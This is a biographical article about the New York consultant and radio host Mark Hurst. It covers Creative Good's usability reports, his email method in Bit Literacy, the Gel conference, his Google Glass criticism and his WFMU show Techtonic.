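# Mark Hurst: from Creative Good to Techtonic on WFMU

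## Who is Mark Hurst, and what did Creative Good do for companies?

Mark Hurst is a New York consultant, writer and radio host who has worked for about thirty years to make digital technology better for the people who use it. In 1997 he founded Creative Good, which advised companies on making their websites easier to use. Since 2017 he has hosted *Techtonic*, a weekly talk show about technology on WFMU, an independent radio station in Jersey City, New Jersey. He turned against the industry he had advised because, he told the podcaster Minter Dial on *Minter Dialogue*, companies had gone from ignoring their customers to looking for ways to exploit them.

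Hurst was born in December 1972 and holds bachelor's and master's degrees in computer science from MIT. His master's thesis, *Configurator* (1995), describes a program for configuring satellite dish hardware. As a student, he also drew a comic strip for the student newspaper and built a personalised online comic called iComix! at the MIT Media Lab, according to iiab.live's *Mark Hurst*, a 2023 copy of his Wikipedia article. He then became director of product development at Yoyodyne, an early internet marketing firm that Seth Godin founded and Yahoo later bought, according to Row's *Mark Hurst* (2003).

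Hurst registered Creative Good on 7 January 1997, at a county clerk's office outside New York City. He was 24 and broke, he recalled in *Creative Good has turned 20. Here's what I've learned* (2017). Most people then used Microsoft's Windows or the older DOS and had to accept the interface Microsoft gave them, but on the web a small team could design its own. Hurst told Dial that he expected such teams to need advice on doing this well. He chose a deliberately modest name for the company because the industry kept promising amazing, world-changing things, and he would have been satisfied with good ones.

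User experience, or UX, is what it is like to use a website, app or device, and also the profession that designs it. Customer experience is wider and covers all of a customer's dealings with a company, online and off, including late parcels as well as confusing web pages. Hurst's founding belief, as he put it in *Why I'm losing faith in UX* (2021), was that a better experience made the customer's life easier and also earned the company more profit or cut its service costs. Creative Good set out to quantify the financial benefit, which was the part a consultant could sell. Hurst later decided that much of the UX profession had turned to exploiting users.

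### Why the first online shops lost customers

In June 1998 Hurst and Robert Seidman, a commentator on the online industry, published a report called *In Search of E-Commerce* through a new research company, Good Reports, at $1,495 a copy. They chose sites with a reputation for success, including Amazon, Dell, Barnes & Noble and Microsoft's travel site Expedia. The faults they found, described in *Report Finds Flaws In Top E-Commerce Sites* (Nicholls, 1998), were mundane. Apple's online store made anyone ordering by mail download Adobe Acrobat Reader, a five-megabyte file, to print the order form. Amazon put its search box on the right side of the page, far from where a buyer would look, and surrounded the process of buying a book with distracting links. America Online did well, partly because it used no toolbars or animated graphics.

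Hurst's explanation was that designers did not understand their visitors. People who had reached a shopping site were already willing to buy, he said, and the site only had to stay out of their way. That is a strong assumption, since many people who walk into a shop are only looking, and it matters for the sums of money that Creative Good later attached to bad design.

Hurst said that many of the sites in the report quietly fixed the faults he had described, and that others hired him. The travel site Travelocity adopted many of his recommendations for its next redesign. Customers would be able to book hotels and buy plane tickets from the home page, the most-used features became simpler, and a form called "Flight Express" became "Book Your Roundtrip Flight Now!" The last change is the most typical of his advice, because it replaced the company's name for a feature with a label that described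 what the form was for.

These details come from Tweney (1999), *Netrepreneur of the Year is a crusader for Web site usability*, a column in the trade magazine *InfoWorld*. The column named Hurst the magazine's first annual Netrepreneur of the Year, for his work in 1998. Dylan Tweney wrote that Hurst had done "more than any other individual to make Web-commerce sites easier to use". The award is recognition from outside the company, but the column's evidence is the report, Hurst's own account of its effects and enthusiastic letters from his clients. It has no sales figures from before and after a redesign.

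### The holiday reports

By November 1999, Phil Terry was chief executive of Creative Good and Hurst, its founder, was president. *Creating Good Customer Experiences* (Chang, 1999), an account of a talk Terry gave at New York University's business school, is the earliest dated source that places Terry in that job, but it is unclear exactly when Terry joined. According to the biography *Phil Terry*, Terry came from the start-up team of the first company Amazon bought, and led Creative Good for 15 years. Terry now publishes as Phyl Terry, and Alibris' *Phyl Terry* uses the pronoun "their".

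In the talk, Terry wanted to cure the industry of "technolust", the love of technology for its own sake, and described a "customer experience gap" between what customers want and what they get. The firm examined this gap in a free report on the 1999 holiday season. In its user tests, 39% of shoppers who tried to buy something failed because the site was too difficult, a figure that the web design firm 37signals quoted in *Don't become a statistic*. Creative Good estimated that these failures could cost online shops more than $6 billion over the season. *Are Holiday Dot Com Ads Doomed to Disappoint?* (Cox, 1999) reports that the firm blamed poor navigation, confusing search and slow checkouts, and more fundamentally a general lack of attention to the customer. The report also advised giving each web page a single goal and deleting anything that does not serve it, according to *Business to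 Consumer E-Commerce*, a course page at the University of Missouri–St. Louis.

In the best worked case, from the next year's report, Creative Good built a prototype of an improved BestBuy.com, the electronics chain's website, and tested it on consumers. *Troubling News for e-Commerce Sites* (Khait, 2000) reports that the prototype quadrupled the conversion rate, the share of shoppers who end up buying. Khait gives neither the starting rate nor the number of people in the test. A rise from 5% to 20% is very different from a rise from 20% to 80%, and in a small test a handful of people can produce either. Creative Good also designed the prototype, ran the comparison and stood to gain from the result. A large improvement is still believable, given how bad the sites were.

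Across all sites tested that year, 43% of shoppers failed to buy, up from 39%, and the checkout accounted for 45% of the failures. Creative Good estimated that $14 billion in sales was at risk and that a better checkout could recover $6 billion of it. The second figure is about 45% of the first, which suggests that the firm counted each failed purchase as a permanently lost sale.

Other researchers measured the same problem, and their results support the diagnosis much better than they support the dollar amounts.

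| Who measured | Period | Attempts or shoppers that failed | Sales lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative Good | Holiday season 1999 | 39% of shoppers in user tests | $6 billion (forecast) |
| Boston Consulting Group | Survey in late 1999 | 28% of purchase attempts | no figure |
| Datamonitor | All of 1999 | no figure | $6.1 billion |
| Creative Good | Holiday season 2000 | 43% of shoppers in user tests | $14 billion (forecast) |
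| Boston Consulting Group and Harris Interactive | Holiday season 2000 | 16 million shoppers | $1.5 billion |

Computerworld's *Survey* (2000) reported that the Boston Consulting Group, a much larger consultancy, surveyed roughly 12,000 North American consumers. The group used a looser definition of a failed purchase, which included completed purchases that left the customer dissatisfied, yet it found a lower failure rate than Creative Good did. Datamonitor's total, reported in Cox (2000), *Poor Customer Service Cost E-Tailers $6 Billion in '99*, is similar to Creative Good's 1999 forecast, but the two aren't directly comparable because Datamonitor's covers twelve months and counts only sales that decent customer service could have saved. A direct comparison is possible for the 2000 season, when Creative Good's forecast was more than nine times the loss that Boston Consulting Group and Harris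 estimated afterwards, based on figures in Cox (2001), *A Good News, Bad News Story*.

A Jupiter Communications survey, reported in ClickZ's *Experienced Internet Shoppers Satisfied with Online Shopping*, gives another reason to doubt the $6 billion. It found that consumers spent about $7 billion online in the 1999 season and were satisfied with the experience. If both numbers were right, nearly half the money people tried to spend online never reached a shop. More likely, many people who gave up on one site bought the item elsewhere or came back the next day. A test session records that as a failure, which it is for the shop that lost the customer, but the industry as a whole still made the sale.

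### Clients, and the credit for "customer experience"

In late 1999 Creative Good's consulting clients included the computer maker Gateway, Macys.com, Travelocity and Flooz.com. Microsoft, Amazon and America Online bought its research. The firm also ran a website with the technology publisher ZDNet that ranked the ten best and ten worst examples of online selling. That November, Amazon was on the best list and Macy's was on the worst. Nothing suggests that companies paid for a place, and being a client evidently did not guarantee a good ranking, but the reports and rankings were advertising for the firm as well as research.

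Then the dot-com boom ended. Creative Good had converted a former sweatshop in Manhattan's Garment District into an office, "but then we laid everyone off", Hurst told the audience at the first Gel, the conference he started in 2003. The firm continued working for decades. Hurst says it had hundreds of client companies. According to Terry's biography, there were 400, including Apple, Facebook and American Express. In 2002 Terry launched the Councils, a network where executives responsible for customer experience shared what they had learned.

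Hurst often gets credit for making "customer experience" a common phrase. *Mark Hurst*, a short biography on the website of the intellectual salon Edge, describes him as "widely credited for popularizing the term" without naming anyone who credits him. Filene, a research institute for credit unions, called him "the original expert on customer experience" in publicity for his webinar, and Hurst himself has written that he "pioneered" the field. All three sources are promotional. The 1999 articles are better evidence, because they show Creative Good pressing the phrase on reporters, investors and business students, and Chang presenting it to her readers as the key idea of a company she had only just heard of. Hurst clearly helped to spread the phrase, but these sources don't show how much of its later success is due to him.

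Hurst spread his ideas partly through his newsletter, which he has written since 1998, for years under the title *Good Experience*. Edge put the number of subscribers at over 39,000.

### The listening lab

The firm's main research method was what it called a listening lab, which Hurst says he pioneered in the 1990s. A lab is a session with one customer, typically an hour long. Creative Good's *Listening Labs* describes the aim as coming as close as possible to what the person would do outside a research setting. Companies usually use usability tests, in which a researcher checks whether people can complete a list of tasks, or focus groups, in which several people give opinions together. Creative Good thought usability tests were contrived, and the name "listening lab" suggests it also thought companies were not hearing much from customers through either method.

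Hurst explained how to run a user research session in *Why it's tiring to run good user research* (2019). The moderator begins by asking about the customer's life, goals and irritations, before showing the product. The customer then leads the way through the site or app while the moderator stays mostly quiet, asking only clarifying questions and giving direction only when needed. The team is looking for an unmet need, something that no available product gives this person. It also notes what people already value and would miss, such as car controls that a driver can find without looking.

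Because nobody has told the customer where to click, the session can turn up problems with the price, the choice of features or the whole business model. Hurst wanted clients to think about these larger questions. Scott Rosenberg heard him tell a Californian audience to step back from button placement and link colours and ask what their goals were and whether their design helped (*The good and the broken*, 2003). Rosenberg found this advice relevant because his employer, the online magazine *Salon*, was struggling to explain to readers that they could either subscribe or get a free day pass.

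Hurst admits that the method is tiring and does not scale. He also calls its findings "unassailable in their legitimacy", which is too strong. A few one-hour sessions can show that a checkout page confuses people, and why, but they don't reliably show how many people it confuses, and somebody still has to interpret what the customer did. He was more careful elsewhere, writing in 2017 that good teams need both statistics and this kind of close observation, and that too many had dropped the observation.

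The other half of the method was having the client's managers watch customers in person. In *Mark Hurst Talks About Listening*, an interview with Michael Grossman of *UX Magazine*, Hurst said that most executives, if they are honest, have never watched a customer. He wanted UX professionals to stop trying to be the expert who "owns" the user experience, to drop the jargon and nine-point frameworks, and to arrange a meeting between the company and its users. He had once written a newsletter column called "Usability Professionals Should Disappear".

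### *Customers Included*

Hurst and Terry turned this practice into a book, *Customers Included*. Hurst announced the first edition on 3 October 2013 in *New book*, a post on the community site MetaFilter, and a second edition followed in 2015. The bookseller's synopsis of the first edition names both as coauthors, while its synopsis of the second names only Hurst, who was by then founder and chief executive.

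The book examines why companies so often fail to give customers what they want. One reason is vanity, as teams launch what they find cool or what their boss likes. Another is a reasoning error that Hurst described to Adrian Swinscoe, a writer on customer service, in *Deliver great customer experience by including your customers* (2013). Companies hear that they should be "customer-centric", with everything revolving around the customer. They see that this is impossible because they also answer to shareholders and others, so they leave the customer out altogether. Hurst agrees that it is impossible and argues only, as the book's title suggests, that customers should have some part in the decision.

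The method has three steps: observe customers directly, discover their key unmet needs, and build agreement across the organisation to meet them. Hurst thinks the first step makes the third easier, because managers who will not listen to one another will listen to a customer they have all just watched.

The case studies range from an African hand pump to the B-17 bomber. Two of the failures are Netflix and SBInet, a surveillance system for the US border. Netflix raised its monthly subscription price by 60% in July 2011 without warning its customers. The Department of Homeland Security launched SBInet, according to Hurst, without involving the people it would affect. SBInet supports the argument better, because an official cannot guess from a desk what a border agent needs on a screen at night, and watching one at work would help. Netflix hardly needed a listening lab to learn that people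 dislike a sudden price rise; it lacked the will to consider its customers. Stories of companies that ignored their customers and failed are also weak evidence unless one counts the companies that ignored them and did well.

HuffPost ran a warm review of the book. The reviewer, who leads hour-long sessions of looking at a single painting, read it because they admired Terry's work on a similar art project. The stories of success and failure held their interest more than the analysis did. The reviewer also repeats Hurst and Terry's advice to trust what customers do over what they say, which can be misleading.

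That advice is also Hurst's reply to an old objection to customer research, that customers do not know what they want. Its supporters cite Steve Jobs, who said that people don't know what they want until they see it, and a line usually credited to Henry Ford, that customers would have asked for a faster horse. Hurst devotes a chapter to Jobs, arguing that he never told companies to ignore customers and in fact advised them to start from the customer experience and work back to the technology. On the faster horse, Hurst told Dial that "what do you want?" is the worst question a researcher can ask, because designing the product is not the customer's job. But customers can show better than anyone how they get through their day and where it goes wrong.

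This is a good answer to the usual form of the objection. But if the customer cannot name the need, the researcher has to infer it (Hurst's own word is "divine"), and two observers of the same session may infer different needs. Having the managers in the room helps them agree, but they can agree on the wrong need, and they would only find out by building the thing and seeing whether people use it.

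Hurst told Grossman that the main driver of a better user experience was political and had nothing to do with the website. He said the most important factor by far was a chief executive who "gets it", and he advised UX professionals without such a chief executive to look for another job.

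## What did he create outside consulting?

Hurst's first book, *Bit Literacy* (2007), is a short guide to managing email and other digital information. He wrote it for computer users rather than chief executives, to help them cope with the technology they already had. He had already started Gel, a conference on what makes any experience good. He and the Creative Good team also made *Brooklyn 1776*, an educational mobile game that won the 2016 Brooklyn Innovation Award for best indie video game, according to Creative Good's *About Mark Hurst*.

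### *Bit Literacy*

A bit is a single one or zero in a computer's memory, but Hurst uses the word for everything digital that reaches a person, including emails, photos, files and web pages. "Bits are heavy" is how he begins the sample chapter put online by Good Experience, his small publishing and conference company. A thousand emails add no weight to a laptop, but they burden the person who has to answer them. Their excess is also harder to see than that of paper, which piles up on a desk.

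Hurst described the effect in Erik Hansen's interview *Hurst, Mark*. Someone with 3,000 messages in their inbox has to keep rereading them to see what still needs doing, and worries about what they have forgotten. He blamed a lack of training. Schools and offices teach "computer literacy", such as how to open a file or print a document, but nobody teaches people what to do with 200 new messages, so they leave them in the inbox. Some let the messages pile up until they are checking email during dinner. Others become what Hurst calls Busy Man, who shouts into his phone at the airport and thinks being in a hurry proves he is important.

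His remedy is to "let the bits go", which means looking for a reason to delete, postpone or filter out whatever arrives. For email, Hurst (2013), in *How to manage your email*, reduced the method to three steps:

1. Move every task out of the inbox and onto a to-do list.
2. Archive or delete everything else.
3. Work from the to-do list and leave the inbox alone.

The first step matters most. People use the inbox as a to-do list because tasks arrive there, but it works poorly as one. Hurst points out that tasks need dates, priorities and text that the user can edit, and no email program of the time offered all three.

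The book gives more detailed rules for individual messages, which the journalist Wade Roush summarised in Xconomy's *How I Declared E-Mail Bankruptcy* (2009). The reader first answers family and friends, then deletes spam and anything sent only for information. The reader deals at once with any work email that needs two minutes or less, a rule Hurst took from David Allen, who wrote *Getting Things Done*. Anything that needs longer goes on the to-do list. The inbox should reach zero at least once every working day.

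Suppose that an office manager finds nine messages on a Tuesday morning.

| Message | What she does |
|---|---|
| Her brother asks if she is free on Sunday | Replies and deletes it |
| Three pieces of spam | Deletes them |
| The building will test its fire alarm at noon | Reads and deletes it |
| A trade newsletter | Skims and deletes it |
| A colleague needs a supplier's phone number | Sends the number and archives the message |
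| Her boss wants comments on a 20-page report today | Puts it on today's to-do list and archives the message |
| A client will send figures next Monday and then wants a quote | Puts it on next Monday's list and archives the message |

Her inbox is empty after perhaps ten minutes, though she hasn't started either of the two large jobs. The benefit is that she decided about each message only once. For the rest of the day she can look at a list that includes the report and leaves out the quote, which she can't prepare yet.

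Hurst measures email overload more by the number of messages sitting in the inbox, which he calls the "message count", than by the number that arrive. Forbes' *The Secrets To E-Mail Nirvana* quotes him as saying that someone who gets 100 emails a day may not be overloaded, while someone who gets ten may be. The distinction is useful, but an empty inbox doesn't prove that a person is keeping up. If each of those hundred emails contains an hour's work, emptying the inbox only moves the overload to the to-do list.

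Beyond email, the book recommends a "media diet", in which readers ask whether every magazine, website and even paragraph is worth their time. Hurst advises them to give files specific names and, out of sympathy for overloaded recipients, to keep messages short. For faster typing, he recommends "bit levers", programs that expand an abbreviation into a longer text. When Hurst types "ea" and a space, for example, his computer fills in his email address. He had also switched to the Dvorak keyboard, an alternative arrangement of the letters, and told Hansen that he needed about a month to reach a reasonable speed.

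The book makes the user responsible for all this. Hurst told Hansen that technology companies want people to believe the next upgrade will make them productive, and he thought people would do better to rely on their own skills. In his consulting work, he blamed the designer when a customer got lost on a website. In *Bit Literacy* he also criticises the software, but he treats the flood of information as a fact of life and writes that bits are far from being "a bad or destructive force".

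### Good Todo

Hurst's method needs a to-do list that can hide a task until the day it becomes relevant. He told Hansen that no existing tool could do this with a forwarded email, so he built one, which he first called Gootodo and later Good Todo. It was online by June 2006, when his former employer Seth Godin mentioned it in *Talking to the future* (2006) on Seth's Blog.

The user forwards an email to an address that contains a day or date. If the office manager sends her client's message to the Monday address, she can put it aside until it appears on Monday's list. *Good Todo*, a review on Mike Vardy's productivity site with screenshots from January 2015, describes how someone who delegates a job by email can also send a blind copy to a future date, as a reminder to check on the job that day. Each day has its own list, and the user can move tasks between days, according to Creative Good's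 *Good Todo*, the app's page in Apple's store.

The reviewer recommended the app for people who use email constantly, but thought fans of elaborate productivity systems would find it too plain. It could repeat a task every weekday or once a week, but not every Monday and Thursday. Categories required the paid version, which cost $3 a month. Gregory Heller attended an earlier presentation of the service by Hurst and reported in *Bit Literacy and GooToDo* that there was "much skepticism" in the audience about whether it would suit many people. Heller found it awkward and wanted the same function inside his existing email program.

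Some readers also complained that the book was an advertisement for the software. Hurst replied that he wished he had not had to build it and hoped other tools would copy the feature. Other tools did copy it, and in *Notes on 'Bit Literacy' by Mark Hurst*, Kaufman recommends a free service that sends emails back on a chosen date. Creative Good still describes Good Todo as "the world's first cross-platform todo list", but doesn't say what counts as cross-platform or which rivals it checked.

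Hansen, who had spent a holiday weekend putting the book into practice, worried that he would postpone too much with the feature he liked best. Hurst answered that people have to be biased towards deleting and deferring because the supply of bits is infinite. That is reasonable for a newsletter, but a task the user has promised to do will come back, and someone who postpones 20 of them to Monday will have all 20 to do that day.

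### Does an empty inbox help?

The clearest support for the method comes from people who tried it. Roush had let his inbox grow to about 15,000 messages before he cleared it, and afterwards he emptied it every day but one. His to-do list had 13 items, and he felt he had his evenings back. A columnist in the Sun Journal got from 1,937 messages to 42 in about 90 minutes, felt "strangely elated", and asked not to be reminded of everything now in storage folders. Both wrote soon after starting, so their columns show that the method is quick to learn and feels good, but not whether people keep it up for years or get more done. Hurst told Hansen that his consulting team's productivity had doubled since the training became mandatory, and that he and Terry credited the training. He didn't explain how they measured it, and a consultancy's productivity also depends on how much work clients send.

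Reviewers liked the book's directness. The critic for The Washington Times (2008), who had about 35,000 messages in a Gmail account, called it "a bracing, hopeful read" that began better than it ended. The critic agreed that nobody should email a Word document to send a short agenda, but thought Hurst went too far in dismissing Word altogether. The critic was also not convinced by the Dvorak keyboard.

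The more serious objection is that search has made tidying unnecessary. The design company 37signals praised the book in *achieving emptiness with bit literacy*, a post on its blog Signal v. Noise, and several readers replied that sorting messages into folders took longer than searching for them later. Hurst largely concedes this in his 2013 version, which has no folders, only an archive and the advice to search it.

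cqtwo's *Infinite Inbox > Inbox Zero* (2009), a post by a blogger at Harvard, recommends *Bit Literacy* but rejects its central goal of an empty inbox. The blogger treats email like a news wire, reading what looks important and letting the rest scroll past unread. When a message matters, the blogger prints it out and puts it on the desk. The printout serves as a to-do list, so the blogger still moves important tasks out of the inbox, as Hurst recommends. They disagree about whether the remaining messages are worth clearing, which probably depends on how much a full inbox bothers a person.

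Research on email habits supports the same conclusion. In *email management (not completely on topic)*, Fast (2003) summarised nearly two decades of it for a mailing list of information architects. Studies had found several distinct styles of handling email and no single best one, much as some people work well at a messy desk. Fast had not read Hurst's advice but suspected it would conflict with these findings, and it does, because Hurst offers everybody the same method.

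### Did the book introduce Inbox Zero?

Merlin Mann wrote about the "empty inbox" method, now better known as Inbox Zero, a year before Hurst's *Bit Literacy* came out in 2007, although Hurst promotes the book on its website as the one that introduced the method. On 4 January, Mann's *Fresh Start* (2006), published on his productivity site, 43 Folders, suggested moving the whole backlog into a separate folder and starting again with an empty inbox. Readers asked for more, and on 13 March he began a series called "Inbox Zero" with *43F Series* (2006).

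Hurst has a much better claim through an earlier work, a free report called *Managing Incoming E-mail*. A member of Fast's mailing list had read it by 20 February 2003, three years before Mann's series. Fried (2004) mentioned it to readers of 37signals' blog in *Managing Email*, and Hurst told Hansen that a couple of hundred thousand people had downloaded it. Its main instruction, as Forbes quotes it, was "Keep the inbox empty". The Forbes article dates from 2004 or later, since it mentions Gmail, which Google launched that year. Hurst could therefore have added the instruction after 2003, but it is hard to imagine what the report would have been about without it.

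The underlying idea is older still. Hurst used the term "bit literacy" in an essay for Richard Saul Wurman's book *Information Anxiety 2* (2001), and *Mark Hurst on bit literacy* (McGee's Musings, 2004) quotes a passage that already recommends "letting go of bits". So Hurst very probably published the method before Mann did, although Mann's name for it is the one that caught on. These dates don't show that Mann took the method from Hurst.

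### Gel

Gel is short for Good Experience Live, after Hurst's newsletter, where he announced the conference in October 2002. Jason Kottke's blog soon advertised early tickets at $395 in *Gel Conference 2003*. *Good Experience Live (GEL)* (Thornton, 2003) gives the price as $495 by February, rising to $695 in April. Hurst wanted to ask what makes an experience good, authentic or meaningful, online or off. "Experience is more than just fixing Web sites", he told the first audience, in notes republished by Gel (2003).

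That audience met at the New-York Historical Society in Manhattan on 2 May 2003. Marissa Mayer of Google, later the chief executive of Yahoo, talked about the decorated logos on Google's home page. Stewart Butterfield, who later co-founded the photo site Flickr and the office chat service Slack, spoke about constraints. Gel's list of talks also includes a Methodist minister on mindfulness, the historian Ken Jackson on New York, and James Howard Kunstler on "The Horror of the Industrial City". The Trachtenburg Family Slideshow Players performed live. In *Gel 2004 coming up*, Kottke picked as his highlights Jackson, Kunstler and the Trachtenburgs, none of whom had anything to do with websites. The blogger Anil Dash concluded from a slideshow of New York characters that an experience often depends more on the people who share it than on the surroundings (*gel writeup*, 2003).

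The humorist Ze Frank, who spoke at the 2003 conference, did not share Hurst's wish to keep email under control. He described his popular web projects and said one principle behind them was intimacy, which meant answering everyone who emailed him, according to the conference's archive page, *Gel 2003*.

By 2005 Gel had grown to a day and a half. The blog steves2cents (2005) reports a choice of 11 activities around New York on Thursday, followed by 17 speakers on Friday, under the theme "Primary Sources". Three years later, one of the activities was a sound walk in Central Park. About a dozen people put on blindfolds, held a rope and followed a guide into the park, and onfocus' *Gel 2008* (2008) reports that nothing sharpened the other senses as well as walking without sight. Activities like this suited a conference about experience because there is a limit to what people can learn about the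 subject by sitting in an audience.

The talks were also meant to feel unrehearsed. Hurst told Chronogram, a Hudson Valley magazine, that he calls his approach "loose-tight", meaning that he controls the schedule strictly so that speakers can be spontaneous. At the 2010 conference, whose theme was "listening", the singer Ysaye Barnwell turned the 350 people in the audience into a choir. Other speakers that year included a former instructor at the US Navy's TOPGUN school, the chief operating officer of the burger chain Shake Shack, and the director of a museum of bad art, according to *Gel 2010*.

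Sal Khan also spoke that year, about the Khan Academy, his free online school. Horn (2010) describes the talk in *The Khan Academy brings Disrupting Class to life*. Khan lived in San Francisco and made videos to help his cousins in New Orleans with their maths homework. He put the videos on the web, where strangers found them. He argued that a video can feel closer than a teacher at the front of a classroom, because a student can stop it, rewind it, or go back to something from two grades earlier without a tutor waiting. As evidence that this worked for all kinds of students, he cited letters he had received, including one from someone who had solved a calculus problem and smiled. Such letters come mostly from people the videos helped, so they are weak evidence about everyone else. By October the academy had more than 1,800 videos and $2 million from Google.

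Jimmy Wales, the founder of Wikipedia, spoke at Gel in April 2005, when the encyclopedia was four years old. He had already given at least two talks about Wikipedia that year, although Gel's own history calls this one his "first-ever talk about Wikipedia". On 26 February, he opened FOSDEM, a meeting of open-source programmers in Brussels, with a 90-minute slot on Wikipedia, according to the schedule of FOSDEM (2005). He asked there for more developers to help run the site, according to The Signpost's *Jimmy Wales asks for more developers at FOSDEM* (2005). On 26 April, two days before Gel began, he gave a lunchtime talk at Harvard, according to the Berkman Center's *On Wikipedia* (2005).

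In 2016 Gel's website made the milder claim that the conference was "the first major stage" for Wikipedia and the Khan Academy. Whether it was depends on what counts as major, though the opening talk at an international conference seems a strong candidate. Khan already had hundreds of thousands of users when he came to Gel. Hurst had a good eye for speakers, and he chose Mayer and Butterfield early, in 2003. But Gel had hundreds of speakers over the years, and some were likely to become better known.

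Hurst took the conference abroad once, to the main library in Copenhagen on 1 September 2006. Experientia's *Exploring good experiences at the Gel 2006 and euroGel 2006 conferences* announced the event as a Europe-wide conversation. Hurst also held Gel Health in New York in 2009. The main conference continued until May 2016. By then he was dismayed at what technology companies were doing to their users, and he suspended it for a decade.

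## Why did he turn against the technology industry and go on the radio?

Hurst was criticising the industry in print more than three years before he stopped holding Gel. On 28 February 2013 he published a column about Google Glass, a headset with a camera and a small display in front of the wearer's eye. Technology journalists were discussing how it felt to wear one and whether it looked silly. In *The Google Glass feature no one is talking about*, Hurst (2013) asked what it would be like to sit near someone wearing one.

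He began with a conversation between two people, one of them wearing the headset. The other suspects that the wearer is only half listening, can't comfortably ask them to take it off, and doesn't know whether it is filming. Hurst then imagined a wearer on a bus, who could record all fifty other passengers, store the video and share it with the world.

Hurst expected readers to object that security cameras already filmed them all day. He replied that Google owned the other parts of a much larger system. It could keep the video on its servers, match faces to the real names on its social network, Google Plus, and turn speech into searchable text. Google could do this without the wearer asking, even years after the bus ride, at the request of a company or a government. He added that he was describing what was technically possible, not what would necessarily happen.

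Hurst did not have to speculate to say that people would be uncomfortable not knowing whether they were on camera. His worst case, a searchable archive of everyone's speech, was more speculative because it required Google to combine several products in a way it had not announced. TechRadar's columnist drew the same distinction, writing that the worst case might be far off but the basic problem was "very real".

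The column also departed from his consulting. A listening lab studies customers, and a customer who loved Glass would have rated it highly. The people Glass harmed were not customers, so listening to customers would not have revealed the problem.

*Outcomes of the Google Glass column* (Hurst, 2013) reports that by 12 March, readers had shared the English version over 16,000 times on Facebook and 6,300 times on Twitter. The column had appeared in six other languages, and the Guardian, the Telegraph and the Wall Street Journal's website had quoted it or run excerpts. It also prompted an episode of the podcast Metacast, *Google Glass and Privacy*, after a listener posted a link. The only public response from Google that Hurst could find was that "behaviors and social norms will develop over time". He took this to mean that people should get used to it.

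Hurst later wrote, in Creative Good's *A zombie wave of surveillance devices* (2025), that he liked to think the column had helped start the backlash that ended Glass. It may have, since it reached many people before Glass went on sale. But he had also predicted that early buyers would give up on Glass if they felt foolish wearing it, and that embarrassment is hard to separate from the worry about privacy. He wrote the 2025 piece because Google had agreed to invest up to $150 million in the eyewear company Warby Parker and its work on new smart glasses.

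### From Gel to Skeptech

Hurst suspended the Gel conference in 2016. According to Gel's own history, the idea of creating good experiences seemed outdated at the time because technology companies were using deceptive interfaces and harmful algorithms to achieve "growth at any cost". Hurst uses that phrase for the business aim he blames for harmful technology. The history was written a decade later, but it is consistent with what he did next.

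On 24 May 2017 he hosted Skeptech, where experts described "the dark side of tech" in their own fields. The publicity, republished in UNAOC's *Skeptech Conference (24 May 2017)* (2017), warned of apps that were addictive, threatened privacy or manipulated people without their knowledge. The speakers included Natasha Dow Schüll, an anthropologist who had studied compulsive gamblers and slot machine designers, and the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff. WFMU's station manager, Ken Freedman, and assistant general manager, Liz Berg, also spoke. Hurst had his own show on the station less than four months later.

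Skeptech was also advertised as "not in Luddite opposition to tech" and as an attempt to help people choose, and perhaps build, better tools. Hurst was still close to his old work as a consultant. Gel's website now lists "Neo-Luddites" among the people whose work encouraged him to revive the conference.

A second Skeptech followed on 26 October at Monty Hall, WFMU's venue in Jersey City, with tickets at $25. Thought Gallery's *Skeptech 2* lists the journalist Jon Ronson, two comedians, and Nancy Lublin, who ran a charity that helps people in crisis by text message. Lublin's inclusion suggests that Hurst had not given up on useful technology.

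### *Techtonic*

The first *Techtonic*, titled "Alexa Doesn't Love You" after Amazon's voice assistant, went out at 6pm on Monday 11 September 2017. Hurst interviewed Scott Heiferman for 28 minutes. Heiferman co-founded Meetup, a website for organising gatherings in person. Hurst then took calls for 20 minutes in a segment called "Creep of the Week", about household devices, such as robot vacuum cleaners, that collect data on their owners.

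Listeners were also writing on the station's live comment board, which is still online at WFMU's *Techtonic with Mark Hurst* (2017). One of them, who liked being able to control the air conditioning from afar, mentioned that Tesla had just sent cars in Florida a software update that gave drivers extra range to escape a hurricane. Hurst suggested the update, which most people would probably call generous, as the next week's creep. He asked whether people shouldn't be able to use the full power of their tools at all times. A carmaker could answer that those drivers had paid for less range, but it would still control the car after selling it.

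The show has since settled into a routine in which Hurst gives a short introduction, interviews a guest, adds his own comments and plays a closing song. WFMU's *Techtonic with Mark Hurst* (2022) already followed this order. The interviews have grown longer. One in March 2026 with Janet Vertesi, founder of the Opt Out Project, lasted about 46 minutes, according to the timings on Play Podcasts. Guests in April included Cindy Cohn, author of *Privacy's Defender*, and the astronomer Samantha Lawler, who discussed Starlink satellites and the danger of a chain reaction of collisions in orbit.

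Hurst also performs sometimes. In *Interview with Techtonic on WFMU Radio in NYC*, the artist Ben Grosser recalls hearing him read aloud Grosser's redacted version of the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Grosser thought the reading was "spectacular" and got in touch, which led to an interview about Silicon Valley's obsession with growth.

WFMU is a freeform station, whose presenters choose what to play, and it depends on donations from listeners. In March 2025 episodes of *Techtonic with Mark Hurst*, Hurst and a co-host asked for pledges as part of the station's annual fundraising marathon. This funding model suits his argument, because a station supported by donations has little reason to track its audience for advertisers.

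*Techtonic* is also a podcast, available from Apple and other services through the show's WFMU home page, *Techtonic with Mark Hurst*. Other stations can broadcast a 58-minute version without sponsorship or appeals for money. More than 40 stations in North America and Europe carry it, according to a listing by the National Federation of Community Broadcasters (NFCB). The listing gives Hurst's address as the contact, so the station count probably comes from him, and the count doesn't show how many people listen. One of the stations, WGXC in New York's upper Hudson Valley, describes the programme in *Techtonic with Mark Hurst* (2026) as the first that WFMU has syndicated in more than 65 years.

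### How Hurst makes his case on air

On 21 September 2026, the guest was Jesse Jarnow, a music journalist who also has a show on WFMU, and the subject was the mobile apps that have replaced paper concert tickets. Jarnow lives in New York, and the show notes for WFMU's *Jesse Jarnow on ticketing apps and live music* (2026) begin with his irritation at having to deal with a giant corporation to hear a local band at a local venue.

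The notes also cover surveillance by Ticketmaster, which asks some buyers to scan their faces and photograph a government ID, and can keep the data from a failed check for three years. New York law requires ticket resellers to guarantee refunds when they don't deliver, but a customer of the resale site StubHub reported receiving neither tickets nor a refund, and getting an automatic reply that nobody monitored the customer service address any more.

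This is effective because by the end the nuisance at the door looks like part of how the companies do business. But the notes also contain a reason for checking identities. The band Animal Collective said bots had attacked the advance sale for its Los Angeles show, and the promoter had to cancel every buyer's code and issue new ones. A seller that can't tell fans from bots will want to know who is buying. Going back to paper tickets would remove the need for an app at the door, but it wouldn't stop bots from attacking sales.

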